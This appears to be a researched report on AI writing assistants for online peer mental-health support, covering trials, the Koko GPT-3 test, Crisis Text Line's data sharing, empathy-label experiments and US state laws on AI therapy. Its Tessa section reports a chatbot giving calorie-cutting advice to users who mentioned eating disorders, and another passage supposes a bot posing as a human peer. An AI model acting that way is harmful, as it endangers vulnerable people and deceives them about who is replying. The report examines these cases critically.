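One American trial may help fill the last column. According to its registration, *Using AI to enhance crisis counseling for suicide prevention* will measure how AI support for crisis counsellors at ProtoCall Services affects their performance and their clients. A limited search found no results from it, and no other field trial from 2025 or 2026 that measured whether seekers felt better or had better outcomes because the person replying had AI help. Koko tried GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on replies to real users, but not in a published controlled trial.

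*AI Versus Human-Delivered Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy for Anxiety Symptoms* reports a trial that measured anxiety in 90 young adults who received therapy exercises from an AI, the same kind of therapy from peer counsellors, or nothing. Anxiety fell in both treated groups, but the trial could not show that either did better than the untreated group. It did not test human supporters who had AI help. Its result still suggests that improvement alone would not show that an assistant helped, because people often post when they feel worst and may improve whatever reply they get.

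### What would a useful trial look like?

A platform could ask members for consent, randomly choose which posts supporters can answer with the assistant, and ask each seeker a day later whether the replies helped. If half of seekers normally say yes, a trial would need about 1,560 seekers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 55%. It would need more if the same supporters answered many of the posts. That is a lot for a small forum, but not for a platform the size of 7 Cups.

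The trial should count posts that get no reply, since an assistant might help most by encouraging people to answer them. Suppose 800 of 1,000 posts get a reply without the assistant, and half of those seekers feel helped, or 400 people. With the assistant, 900 posts might get a reply and 48% of those seekers might feel helped, or 432 people. Each reply would be slightly less likely to help, but more people would feel helped overall. A study like the HAILEY trial, in which everyone has to reply to every post, can't detect this benefit.

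## What harm can AI assistance do in these communities?

Some harms have happened on live services, some have appeared only in experiments, and others are fears voiced in interviews. Three cases on live services drew wide criticism: a test of AI drafts at Koko, the sharing of crisis messages with the company Loris, and dieting advice from the chatbot Tessa. Only the Koko case involved an AI that helped peers write.

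### The Koko test

On 6 January 2023, Koko's co-founder Rob Morris announced on Twitter that the service had supported about 4,000 people with the help of GPT-3. On Koko, a bot asks someone a few questions and passes their short, anonymous post to another user, who writes back. In an October 2022 test, the person replying could ask GPT-3 for a draft, then edit, send or reject it. Users sent about 30,000 AI-assisted messages before Koko ended the test after a few days, according to Gizmodo's *A Mental Health App Tested ChatGPT on Its Users*.

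Morris wrote that recipients rated these messages significantly higher than ones people wrote alone, and that response times fell by half, to well under a minute. But he added that the approach stopped working when "people learned the messages were co-created by a machine". Many readers concluded that Koko had hidden the AI from thousands of people in distress and told them afterwards.

Morris denied this in Vice's *Startup Uses AI Chatbot to Provide Mental Health Counseling* (2023). He said that AI-assisted messages had carried the notice "written in collaboration with kokobot", that recipients could decide whether to read them, and that Koko had explained the idea when people joined. He told Gizmodo that the "people" in the tweet were himself and his team, who had found the messages formulaic. He later told Hepburn, in *Mental Health Tech Expert Says AI Can Help People*, that both writers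 and recipients had opted in.

Even if every message carried the notice, recipients may not have learned much from it. They already knew the Koko bot as the menu that collected their posts, so they couldn't tell from its name alone that a language model might have written the reply. Edwards pointed out in *Controversy erupts over non-consensual AI mental health experiment* that Koko's introduction also promised to connect them with "real people who truly get you".

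No ethics board reviewed the test. Morris argued that it would have been exempt from the usual consent rules because Koko collected no identifying information and didn't plan to publish. Luke Stark, a media scholar at Western University in Canada, told Vice that deceiving potentially vulnerable people should always raise concern. The linguist Emily Bender asked who would be accountable for a harmful suggestion, and whether Koko was leaving that responsibility to the members who chose to use the AI. The notice partly addresses Stark's concern about deception but doesn't settle who is accountable. Koko later said that its clinical advisory board would discuss ethics review for future work.

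Because Koko didn't publish the test, nobody outside the company can check the reported benefits. Morris gave no average ratings and told NBC News that he had no official data to share, according to *A Mental Health Tech Company ran an AI Experiment on Real Users* (2023). His "p < .001" means that chance alone would rarely produce such a difference, but the difference could still be small. If Koko compared 30,000 assisted messages with 30,000 others, and the ratings were independent, a gap of 0.03 standard deviations would have been enough to produce that result. There is no data on harm either, and Gizmodo noted that the complaints came from Twitter users, not Koko users.

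### Where private messages can end up

Crisis Text Line, an American text helpline, shared anonymised conversations with Loris.ai, a for-profit company started by the helpline's founder. Loris used them to develop AI that helps customer service staff gauge customers' moods and word replies. After Politico reported this in January 2022, the helpline stopped sharing data within days and asked Loris to delete what it had, according to the BBC's *Mental health helpline ends data-sharing relationship*. The helpline said Loris had accessed no data since early 2020.

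In *Crisis Text Line, from my perspective* (2022), danah boyd, a founding board member and technology ethics specialist, explains how the board came to agree to share texters' messages with Loris. The helpline first used the messages to train its own counsellors, then let vetted researchers study them, and later gave Loris controlled access on similar terms. The board refused to sell data outright, but the helpline needed income and kept a stake in the company. Loris originally planned to train people outside the helpline, which boyd hoped would reduce the need for a crisis line. Each step was a fairly small extension of the last, but together they led from using messages to help people in crisis to using them to improve customer service. The board concluded that it had been wrong to share the data.

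Texters had formally agreed to the helpline's terms, which it sent in an automatic reply to every first message, but boyd never expected anyone in crisis to read them. The privacy group EPIC argued that commercial use of such messages is unethical even if the helpline removes identifying details first. None of these accounts describes a texter being identified from the data. The documented harm is that people lost control over what they had confided, and others may now hesitate to confide anything.

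A writing assistant can expose confidences in a similar way. When a supporter pastes a seeker's words into a general chatbot, the seeker hasn't agreed to it, even formally. This matters more for a private chat than for a post on an open forum, which anyone can read. A built-in assistant protects seekers better if the platform runs the model itself or has a contract that stops the AI company from reusing the text. The Loris case suggests that the platform should also promise its members not to find new uses for the text later if money runs short.

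### Tessa's dieting advice

Researchers designed the chatbot Tessa to help prevent eating disorders. According to Michigan Public (2023), AI capabilities added later caused it to give weight-loss advice. The National Eating Disorders Association (NEDA), an American charity, was promoting Tessa while closing its human-run helpline. Sharon Maxwell, who had struggled with an eating disorder for years, tried the chatbot and said that everything it suggested had contributed to her disorder.

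According to CBS News, critics said Tessa recommended counting calories and cutting them substantially. Some users said it kept recommending dieting after they mentioned an eating disorder, Patient Safety Learning reported. NEDA took Tessa offline at the end of May 2023, acknowledging in a statement quoted by Fortune (2023) that the chatbot "may have given information that was harmful". The evidence comes from users' accounts and screenshots, so it shows what Tessa wrote but not how many people followed the advice.

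A reviewer who knew about eating disorders would probably have deleted this advice, especially after the user mentioned having one. An untrained peer might have let it through, because counting calories is ordinary health advice for many people and the sentence names no disorder or medicine. An automatic check for diagnoses and drug names could miss it too. In an eating disorder community, a peer who is still ill might even agree with it. The advice could then do more harm than it did coming from Tessa, because it would seem to come from someone who had been through the same thing.

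Human review also wouldn't have fixed the system. Tessa's behaviour changed after its original designers had finished their work, and a member of the public found the problem. A peer supporter who sees one draft at a time might delete a bad suggestion and tell nobody, while other supporters receive the same one. The platform therefore needs to make bad drafts easy for supporters to report and to retest the assistant after every change.

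### Does an AI label make a reply less comforting?

In experiments covered by the review *AI-Generated Empathy*, people tended to rate AI's wording as more empathetic than human wording, but they rated a text as less empathetic if they thought an AI wrote it.

*Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies with 6,282 people. Participants described their own emotional situations and received AI-written replies labelled as coming from either a human or an AI. They found the replies labelled as human more empathetic and supportive, and felt better after reading them.

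Participants who suspected that AI had helped write a reply labelled as human found it less empathetic and supportive. This is the closest evidence to AI-assisted peer support, but the researchers didn't assign these suspicions at random, so a reply that seemed cold may have made people suspect AI, rather than the suspicion making the reply seem cold.

*Human attribution of empathic behaviour to AI systems* (Festor, Snels and Kleinberg, 2026) found a smaller effect. Each participant rated five pieces of relationship advice on scales from 1 to 5. People had written half of the texts and GPT-4 the other half, and each text's author label was assigned regardless of who had written it. In the first experiment, with 641 people, the labels made no significant difference. In the second, with 500 people and a more prominent label, naming an AI as the author lowered average ratings of quality from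 3.91 to 3.60 (0.26 standard deviations) and of emotional empathy from 3.41 to 3.08 (0.21 standard deviations).

In this study, emotional empathy meant that the author seemed to have had similar feelings or experiences, which is much of what a peer offers. It was the only one of the four measures on which GPT-4's texts had no advantage. But the participants were imagining a friend's break-up, so someone who needs support might react more strongly to a label. Of the 931 people who started the first experiment, 288 couldn't correctly recall their instructions, which included the label. Koko's recipients may have overlooked its notice just as easily.

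*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) “Empathy”?* compared ChatGPT's and doctors' answers on a forum. Who wrote an answer and who readers believed wrote it both had large effects on its empathy rating. Ratings were highest when ChatGPT had written the answer but readers believed a doctor had. A platform that cares only about ratings therefore has a reason not to disclose that it uses AI.

An AI label may put some people off a reply that they would have found comforting. In *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* (Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht, 2026), participants picked a human or an AI reply, knowing which was which. In the first three of four studies, they chose the human reply 57 to 62% of the time, yet they rated the AI replies they did choose as more empathetic. The gap was 0.83 points on a seven-point scale in one study, where undergraduate research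 assistants wrote the human replies, but only 0.18 in another, where the human replies were carefully selected.

### Honesty or comfort

Telling seekers that AI helped write a reply can make it less comforting, but hiding this can deceive them. One argument against disclosure is that someone in distress needs comfort more than they need to know how a reply was written. Another is that people don't usually mention help from a friend or a spellchecker, although a spellchecker only corrects a message, while AI may supply the sympathy in it. If seekers would value a reply less after learning that AI wrote most of it, then AI's part matters to them, and hiding it exploits their false belief that a peer wrote the reply.

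Members may also discover AI use that was kept secret. Morris said he could learn to recognise messages that Koko's users had barely edited, and regular forum members might too. One participant interviewed by Kim and colleagues feared that a suicidal person who discovered AI's role would think "you can't even be bothered to sit down and write out a comment". Another called it a violation of trust. These are predictions, and none of the label experiments measured what happens when someone relies on a reply and later learns that AI helped write it. Discovery could also make members doubt replies that people wrote without AI, a spillover that participants feared.

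Disclosing that AI wrote a reply seems to have only a modest downside by comparison. In the first experiment by Festor and colleagues, GPT-4's advice averaged 3.91 for quality when it was labelled as AI, while human advice labelled as human averaged 3.64. The human advice scored higher for emotional empathy, at 3.46 against 3.23, though that difference could be due to chance. This suggests that readers can still think well of advice they know AI wrote, though they may find it less empathetic.

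Platforms should therefore disclose substantial AI help and describe it accurately. A note such as "I wrote this, and AI helped me with the wording" might leave readers feeling more comforted than a plain "AI-generated" label would, but these experiments tested only labels that named a human or an AI as the author.

### What AI replies gain and lack

*Linguistic Comparison of AI- and Human-Written Responses to Online Mental Health Queries* uses 24,114 posts and 138,758 human replies from 55 mental health communities on Reddit, dating from 2018 to March 2024. It compares the human replies with those from GPT-4-Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Mistral-7B, which were given the same posts without further instructions. The table shows the results for GPT-4-Turbo, and the other models followed similar trends.

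| Measured by software | AI replies compared with members' replies |
|---|---|
| Empathy | 19% higher |
| Emotional support | 62% higher |
| Informational support | 20% higher |
| Formality | 30% higher |
| Years of schooling needed to read them | About 11, compared with 7 |
| Words such as "I" and "me" | 70% fewer |
| Words such as "we" and "us" | 71% fewer |
| References to the past | 62% fewer |
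| Variety from one reply to the next | 57% lower |

The AI replies seem more supportive by most of these measures, but a clinical psychologist on the team was less impressed. The psychologist's ratings of 100 replies, on scales from 1 to 5, averaged 5.00 for factual accuracy and 1.14 for potential harm, but only 1.82 for emotional attunement and 2.64 for responding to the person's situation. The replies were polite and correct, but often formulaic. One congratulated someone on controlling their "face skin picking", although the post was about ingrown hairs on their legs.

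The AI's low use of "I", "we" and references to the past fits with its lack of personal experience. When someone asked about the antidepressant Lexapro, members described how it had worked for them and asked follow-up questions, while the AI listed benefits and side effects. The AI also used about three times as many health-related words as members did, which could add to the shift towards clinical vocabulary that peer workers fear.

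A supporter can add a memory or a question to an AI draft, so an assisted reply needn't have all these faults, and newer models with good instructions should do better than these did. The lack of variety may be harder for an individual supporter to correct. Someone who asks a chatbot for comfort sees one answer and may never notice that others get much the same. In a forum thread, five supporters may each post a slightly edited draft without being careless, but the seeker gets five versions of one reply and loses the benefit of asking five people.

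### Drafts that people barely read

A human check protects seekers only if the supporter reads the draft carefully. One person interviewed by Kim and colleagues imagined a supporter posting an AI reply that began "I'm really glad to hear that" under a post about something terrible. The participant also worried that people would use the tool to post spam. Koko's halved response times could mean that people found words faster or that they spent less time reading.

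Studies in other settings suggest that the worry is reasonable. In *Content-Driven Local Response* (2025), an email experiment, participants were told what their replies should contain. When they used AI text without first telling the AI what they wanted, their replies followed those instructions only 50% of the time. Paid participants may hurry more than people who chose to help a stranger, but a volunteer with several chats open also has reasons to hurry.

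Experts can also trust AI drafts too much. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, studied nine eye doctors using such drafts to answer 144 questions about cataract surgery. The drafts were generally accurate, but the researchers found some errors and signs of automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's answer without checking it enough. When doctors told the AI what to change instead of editing the text themselves, they saved effort but introduced errors.

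Missing information may be particularly hard to notice because nothing on the page looks wrong. *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) examined 1,570 AI drafts of messages to patients, of which clinicians used 132. Software found 0.27 errors per draft in those they used and 0.69 in those they discarded, so clinicians tended to avoid the worse drafts. But the used drafts more often failed to direct a patient to more urgent care. The difference was only 1.1 percentage points, or one or two drafts, and clinicians may have added the missing advice before sending. Still, a peer supporter has less training and could easily overlook a missing crisis referral in a draft that reads well.

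### Dependence and loss of skill

Supporters might also stop thinking about the person they are answering. One person Kim and colleagues interviewed said that an easy draft "takes away the thought process" of working out what the other person needs. This participant would use PeerPen to answer an anonymous stranger but not someone they knew. Yet the same participant felt that the tool had improved how they would approach distressing posts, and five participants said that it showed them things to say that they wouldn't have thought of. The HAILEY trial found little overreliance, but it was brief, and Kim and colleagues' participants used a prototype for only an hour. Neither study can show whether, over a year, supporters would learn more from these tools than they would lose by thinking less.

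Supporters may lose confidence in their own words before they lose any skill. Festor and colleagues describe a study by Osborne and Bailey (2025) in which people rated their own advice as less authentic after seeing ChatGPT's. A member who writes "I've been there, it's rubbish, I'm sorry" may decide it looks feeble beside the assistant's polished paragraph and ask it for a draft next time. To test this, a platform could give some volunteers the assistant for several months, then compare their unaided replies with those of volunteers who never had it. It could also count how many of the first group stop replying when the assistant is unavailable.

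Describing a bad period to someone who is going through one can also help the supporter make sense of it and feel less alone. A supporter who posts an AI draft about loneliness, instead of writing about the months they spent eating lunch in their car, saves a few minutes but may miss that benefit.

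## What do the law and official guidance allow?

Lawmakers have paid little attention to AI that helps one forum member answer another. Since 2025, though, several US states have restricted AI in therapy, and others have passed rules for companion chatbots. Whether these laws cover a peer support assistant depends mostly on how they define therapy, peer support and companionship.

### What the Illinois act covers

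Illinois passed the most relevant of these laws, the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*, in August 2025. The act defines therapy as services provided to diagnose, treat or improve someone's mental or behavioural health. Only licensed professionals may provide, advertise or offer therapy to the public in Illinois, including therapy through "Internet-based artificial intelligence". The word "improve" could cover kind forum replies written to make someone feel better, so without an exemption the act might make ordinary peer support illegal.

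The act's definition of therapy excludes peer support, and a later clause exempts peer support from the whole act. The same clause exempts religious counselling, and public self-help materials that don't purport to offer therapy. To qualify as peer support, a service must come from people with lived experience of mental health conditions or of recovery from substance use, and aim to offer "encouragement, understanding, and guidance without clinical intervention".

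The act doesn't define "clinical intervention". Diagnosis and treatment advice would probably both count, but a regulator could interpret the term differently. The act's definition of a peer also requires lived experience, so a 7 Cups volunteer who has never had a mental health problem may not count as a peer. On a strict reading, that volunteer could be offering unlicensed therapy. The legislature probably didn't intend this, since the act's stated purpose includes respecting access to community-based support.

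Licensed professionals have much less freedom to use AI. They may use it for administrative work such as scheduling, and for "supplementary support" such as keeping notes, if they take full responsibility for how it is used. Before AI records or transcribes a session, the client must agree in writing, and accepting general terms of use doesn't count. These consent rules don't apply to peer support, so they wouldn't have settled the dispute over Koko's test.

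Professionals also may not let AI make therapeutic decisions on its own, produce treatment plans without their review, detect emotions or hold "therapeutic communication" with clients. This term covers any interaction in a clinical or professional setting that aims to diagnose, treat or address a mental health concern, including offering empathy or reassurance to someone in distress. Neither of the uses the act permits can involve therapeutic communication, so a strict reading would stop a therapist from having AI draft a sympathetic message to a client, even if the therapist edited every word, though an untrained peer could use the same tool under the exemption.

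The state's Department of Financial and Professional Regulation enforces the act. After a hearing, it can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation, depending on the harm and the circumstances. The act doesn't specify how to count violations. If 300 of an assistant's 30,000 drafts suggested a disorder, the maximum penalty would be $3 million if each suggestion counted as a violation, or $10,000 if the whole service counted as one.

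### Three tools under the Illinois exemption

The act does not mention tools that help peers, so applying it to them is a matter of interpretation.

If an assistant softens a peer's wording, for example by suggesting "It doesn't sound stupid to me" in place of "Don't feel stupid!", the exemption very probably applies, because a person with lived experience is still providing the support and the change adds nothing clinical. The company that makes the tool has no lived experience, but it offers writing help to the supporter, not therapy to the seeker. The case for the exemption gets weaker as the AI writes more. If a supporter posts full drafts without reading them, a regulator could reasonably ask whether a person is providing the service at all.

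A second tool shows the supporter the note "This may be undiagnosed ADHD." If the supporter passes the guess on, the reply contains something close to a clinical intervention. The supporter might not lose the exemption over one such reply, because the definition depends on what the service is intended to offer, and peers guessed at disorders long before AI. The developer is in a worse position, because it would be hard to argue that a tool designed to suggest disorders is meant to work without clinical intervention.

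The developer could be at risk even if the supporter never repeats the suggestion, because the tool itself might count as a service provided to diagnose someone. The developer could respond that it offers nothing to the seeker, who never sees the tool, but the act doesn't resolve this question.

The third case is a bot that posts as "Sam", who has "been there too". Software is not an individual with lived experience, so the peer support exemption doesn't cover it. That alone doesn't make the bot illegal, because the ban applies only to therapy. If Sam just chats about films, it probably isn't providing therapy. But if Sam responds to people in distress to help them feel better, the service fits the act's broad definition of therapy. The developer might try to rely on the exemption for self-help materials, though a personal conversation is very different from a leaflet.

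Sam is the most likely of the three to break the act, and the offence would be unlicensed therapy. The act has no general ban on bots that pose as humans, so Sam's false claim to be a person would not itself be the offence.

### Other states' rules for peers

*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Maine, Rhode Island, Tennessee, Vermont, Illinois and Nevada. These states' laws restrict different things, and not all of them treat peers as Illinois does. The table covers four of the laws.

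| State | Main restriction | Position of peer supporters |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, including through AI | Exempt by name |
| Colorado | Nobody may present an AI as providing psychotherapy, and professionals face limits on using it | Not mentioned, but many wellness tools are exempt |
| Maine | Only licensed professionals may offer therapy, including through AI | The original bill counted certified peers as professionals |
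| Vermont | Only mental health professionals may offer mental health services, except in approved research | The House version counted some peers as professionals |

The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services* forbids wording in an AI system's advertising, interface or output that implies that the system provides psychotherapy or that a licensed professional stands behind it. It also forbids suggesting that users' data has protection comparable to a therapist's confidentiality. The bill as introduced would have barred anyone but a regulated professional from offering psychotherapy, but the signed act has no such clause and is narrower than a ban.

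These rules do not apply to tools for self-help, coaching, reflection and similar purposes, provided the tools don't diagnose or treat disorders and clearly disclose that they are no substitute for clinical care. An assistant that revises peers' replies could probably qualify, but not if it suggests disorders. An exempt assistant can still be unsafe. Colorado's list of exempt tools includes breathing exercises, for example, which an assistant for peers should avoid introducing. The act also doesn't specify who must see the disclosure, so a supporter might see it on every draft while the seeker never does.

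Earlier versions of bills in Maine and Vermont counted some peer supporters as professionals. The bill first put to the Maine Legislature listed certified intentional peer support specialists and recovery coaches alongside therapists and psychiatrists. The version that passed the Vermont House included peer support providers whom the state licenses, certifies or keeps on a roster. Neither text is the final law, so a platform would need to check the enacted definitions. Maine's governor signed the amended bill, *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), in April.

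If those definitions survived, certified peers must follow the same AI rules as clinicians. Orrick's *Maine*, a law firm's summary, describes a limit much like the one in Illinois, with AI allowed only for administrative and supplementary support. A certified peer in Maine might then have less freedom to use a drafting tool than an anonymous forum member in Illinois. Vermont's law seems more permissive. DHInsights (2026) quotes a provision that lets professionals use AI tools that comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, if they first review and approve any mental health services. A peer who edits a draft before posting it might meet that condition. An anonymous volunteer who is not on any state's roster would have to argue that their replies aren't mental health services.

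*5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (Becker's Behavioral Health, 2026) summarises two of the remaining laws. From January 2027, only licensed professionals may provide or advertise therapy in Rhode Island, and they may not use AI to make independent therapeutic decisions. Tennessee's law, in force since July 2026, forbids developing or deploying AI that presents itself as a qualified mental health professional. An assistant that makes no such claim should comply with Tennessee's law, whoever uses it. Nevada, like Illinois, passed its law in 2025. A platform shouldn't assume that Rhode Island, Tennessee or Nevada has an exemption like Illinois's.

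### Why the counts differ

Other lists of states with bans differ from Ruder's. In April, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* (2026) listed Idaho, Nevada, Utah, Illinois and Tennessee. In June, Greenberg Traurig's *Behavioral Health Law Ledger* (2026) grouped Colorado with Illinois, Nevada, Tennessee and Utah.

Timing explains some of this, because several states passed laws between April and June. Missouri's legislature had also sent a ban to its governor when Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) appeared. The rest depends on what counts as a ban. Some laws stop unlicensed people and companies from offering therapy through AI, while others only restrict how a chatbot describes itself. Hooper Lundy's *Nebraska and Maine Pass Laws Addressing Chatbots and Mental Health* covers both kinds. Maine's law is the first kind, and Nebraska's is the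 second, forbidding a chatbot from presenting itself as designed to provide professional mental health care. Ruder's list leaves out Nebraska but includes Tennessee, which has a similar rule.

For a peer community, whether a rule covers claims or services matters more than how many rules there are. The community can comply with a rule about claims by being careful with its labels and drafts, but to comply with a rule about services, it has to work out whether its members are providing therapy.

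### California's vetoed bill

California nearly enacted a similar law. The Assembly passed SB 903 by 74 votes to 1 and the Senate gave final approval by 40 to 0, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 30 September 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903* (2026), which shows no override vote.

According to Becker's Behavioral Health's *California AI therapy bot ban heads to governor's desk*, the bill would have stopped anyone from offering or advertising therapy provided by a companion chatbot, and would have limited licensed professionals to much the same uses of AI that Illinois allows. The California Board of Behavioral Sciences' *Bill Analysis* (2026) lists the state's psychological association and its association of marriage and family therapists among the sponsors. The bill was aimed at chatbots and licensed professionals, so it probably would not have covered an assistant for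 unpaid peers, and the veto changes little for them.

### Do companion-chatbot laws apply?

California's SB 243, signed in 2025, requires chatbots that people use for companionship to disclose clearly that they aren't human and to follow safety rules when someone shows signs of distress or suicidal thoughts, according to StateScoop's *Newsom vetoes AI safety bill aimed at companion chatbots*. The company operating the chatbot must have a crisis protocol that includes referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. Washington's law also requires companion chatbots to flag and respond to thoughts of self-harm, according to Engine.

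MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026) lists 11 states with companion-chatbot laws by mid-2026. California has since added protections for children in SB 1119, which requires independent child safety audits and lets a child who suffers actual harm, or a parent on the child's behalf, sue (WilmerHale, *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation*, 2026).

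A writing assistant probably isn't a companion chatbot under SB 243, which defines one as a system that gives human-like responses, can meet someone's social needs and can keep up a relationship over several interactions. A button that suggests a kinder sentence does not keep up a relationship. It is less clear whether the definition covers an assistant with a chat window, where a supporter might talk through a distressing thread night after night, or a practice tool that plays the same lonely newcomer for weeks. Being part of a larger platform may not exempt an assistant either. Engine points out that Georgia's law has no exemption for chatbots embedded in other platforms.

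Even if one of these laws did apply, its crisis protocol could miss the seeker. The protocol responds to what the user expresses, and the assistant's user is the supporter. When a supporter asks for help with a post about suicide, the software might show a helpline number to the supporter but not to the seeker who wrote the post. The supporter may need the number too, but the platform would still have to decide how to get help to the seeker.

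### When does software become a medical device?

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing, treating, curing, mitigating or preventing a disease or other condition. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices, can infer this intended use from the product's advertising, design and distribution. A tool can therefore be a medical device even if its maker states in the terms of service that it is not.

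Under this test, tools that look alike can be classified differently. An assistant has no medical purpose if its maker describes it as helping members write kinder replies, but the same assistant does have one if the maker advertises it as spotting depression in posts. US law excludes software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to disease, as well as some software that gives recommendations to health professionals who can check the reasons for themselves. Peer supporters are not health professionals, so a tool that suggested diagnoses to them wouldn't qualify for the second exclusion.

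Crisis detectors are harder to classify. If the software scores how likely a named member is to attempt suicide, and the platform acts on the score, that begins to look like assessing a medical condition, whereas a developer might argue that sending a post to a moderator is ordinary moderation.

An FDA advisory committee met in November 2025 to discuss mental health devices based on generative AI, none of which the agency had authorised by then. The committee focused on software that treats patients, such as a chatbot that a doctor might prescribe for depression, so it gave little guidance on tools for peer support.

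European Union and British rules also start from the maker's intended purpose. In the EU, software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment usually needs an assessment by an independent body before it goes on sale. In Britain, the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency's 2025 guidance on digital mental health technology considers what the software does as well as its purpose. Both sets of rules would probably cover a tool that suggests a user has ADHD, but not one that only revises tone. An international forum could therefore need approval in several places to offer diagnostic suggestions, which its members may not want.

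### What psychologists advise

In a November 2025 health advisory, the American Psychological Association warned people not to rely on generative AI chatbots or wellness apps as a substitute for care from a qualified professional. It has also urged regulators to act against chatbots presented as licensed therapists.

The advisory is for people who talk to AI themselves, but some of its reasoning also applies to AI that assists peer supporters. A supporter who can't judge clinical advice gains nothing from seeing it before the seeker does. The warning about replacing professional care is less relevant, because peer support doesn't claim to be professional care. But the same concern applies if a community stops suggesting doctors because its replies have become so fluent.

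### Protection or less help

Supporters of bans argue that therapy requires a trained person who is accountable for mistakes. Amy Kuhn, who sponsored Maine's bill, told legislators that therapeutic decisions depend on a professional's training, experience and ethical judgement, the Sun Journal reported. A state can take away a therapist's licence but has no equivalent for a chatbot. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 903 (Padilla)* (2026) adds that some companion chatbots that purported to give therapeutic advice had "led to tragic outcomes". People looking for help may also struggle to tell a tested service from an untested one when both are described as therapy.

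The argument against banning AI therapy is that a ban doesn't make therapists easier to find. Nearly a third of Californians live in areas with too few mental health providers, according to the Office of Senator Steve Padilla's *California Legislature Moves to Ban Dangerous AI Therapy Bots*, which supports SB 903. People in those areas who lose access to a therapy chatbot may turn to a general one that makes no claims about therapy. A broadly worded law can also restrict more than lawmakers intend. When Newsom vetoed a separate bill on children's use of chatbots in 2025, he warned that it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" (Newsday, 2025). Most state laws on AI therapy are less than a year old, so it is too early to tell whether they have led people to better help or only reduced the help they get.

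The case for banning an assistant is weaker than the case for banning a therapy chatbot, because a person decides what to send and the reply doesn't claim to be treatment. Where there are no clinicians, that person may be the only one awake to answer. But a volunteer-run forum with members in every state can't easily pay a lawyer to find out whether those members count as peers in Illinois, professionals in Vermont or neither in Colorado. It may switch off its assistant to be safe, and some members will then paste posts into a general chatbot. Legislators could reduce this uncertainty by stating that the peer support exemption covers help with wording but not tools that diagnose or bots that pose as people.
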